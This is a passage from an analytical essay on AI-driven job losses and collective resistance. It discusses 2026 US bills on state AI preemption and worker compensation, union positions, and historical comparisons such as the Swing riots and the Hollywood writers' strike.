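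Some states and cities already make companies disclose when they use AI in decisions about hiring or layoffs, but the rules are patchy and Congress could override them. A bipartisan draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would weaken state and local powers over data centres, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The institute, which campaigns against the bill, calls it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. On 30 November opponents protested at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House.

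Compensation has brought private and public employees together more easily. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net for displaced workers. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes praise for it from the presidents of the Teamsters, who mostly represent private-sector workers such as lorry drivers, and the American Federation of Teachers. The teachers' union can support the bill while still training teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and opposing a national moratorium on data centres. But the bill would compensate workers for losing their leverage without preserving it, and a later Congress could cut the payments.

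*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the August 2026 convention of AFSCME, a large union of public employees, argues that officials are using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and outsource services when budgets are short. Federal employees' unions fought the 2025 job cuts mainly in court. None of these campaigns involved service members. Since 1978, US law has barred them from joining a union that would bargain for them, so they could not easily have taken part in an organised way.

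### Fast and slow losses compared

The cases differ in how quickly people lost work and in who helped them:

| Group | Speed of the loss | Help from others | What the group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire croppers | About a generation | Almost none from soldiers | Very little |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | About two decades of faster adoption | Craftsmen and some magistrates | Temporary pay rises and perhaps slower adoption |
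| Workers exposed to robots | Decades | Weakening unions | Little that resulted from joint action |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Mostly still to come | Striking actors | Contract limits on AI |

The writers acted as Powell's model would predict for a group that expects to grow weaker. They used their leverage while studios still needed them, and like New York's typesetters they secured promises in a contract. Both groups had strong unions that could look ahead and organise a long strike. The farm labourers had no union and rose up only after machines had taken much of their winter work. A group may therefore need an organisation as well as a warning to act in time.

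Powell's model also suggests that slow losses provoke less resistance, which fits the quiet response to robots but fits the Swing riots less well. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810, but the riots did not come until 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions abroad. They then spread quickly, with more unrest in parishes close to the first riot. This resembles Granovetter's model of a crowd, in which discontent builds without visible effect until a small change brings out large numbers of people.

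Neither model includes people's beliefs about what caused their loss. Robots and Chinese imports reduced incomes by similar amounts, but only robots reduced presidential turnout. If people think AI is inevitable, even a sudden loss affecting everyone might produce less resistance than the models imply. But the campaigns against data centres show that many people do not think AI is inevitable, perhaps because they can see the building and know which council has to approve it.

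The construction unions behave much like the groups in the voting example that let others lose because they gain from it. This may not be short-sighted. Robots will probably take longer to replace electricians than software takes to replace clerks, so an electrician near retirement may never need the clerks' help. The Kaiser nurses are a counterexample, but there is too little evidence to say how often groups behave like them. Historians and journalists are also more likely to record a sympathy strike than the many occasions when nobody walked out.

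The evidence is weakest on what happens when workers, soldiers and officials all lose their leverage at once. The government still depended on soldiers and officials while the croppers and farm labourers were losing their work, and it still does. These cases can therefore show whether people who kept their leverage used it for others, but not what happens when nobody has any left. They also do not show whether soldiers would side with displaced workers if machines were about to replace soldiers too. Soldiers in Sweden and the Netherlands can join unions, so a joint campaign might be easier to organise there than in the United States.
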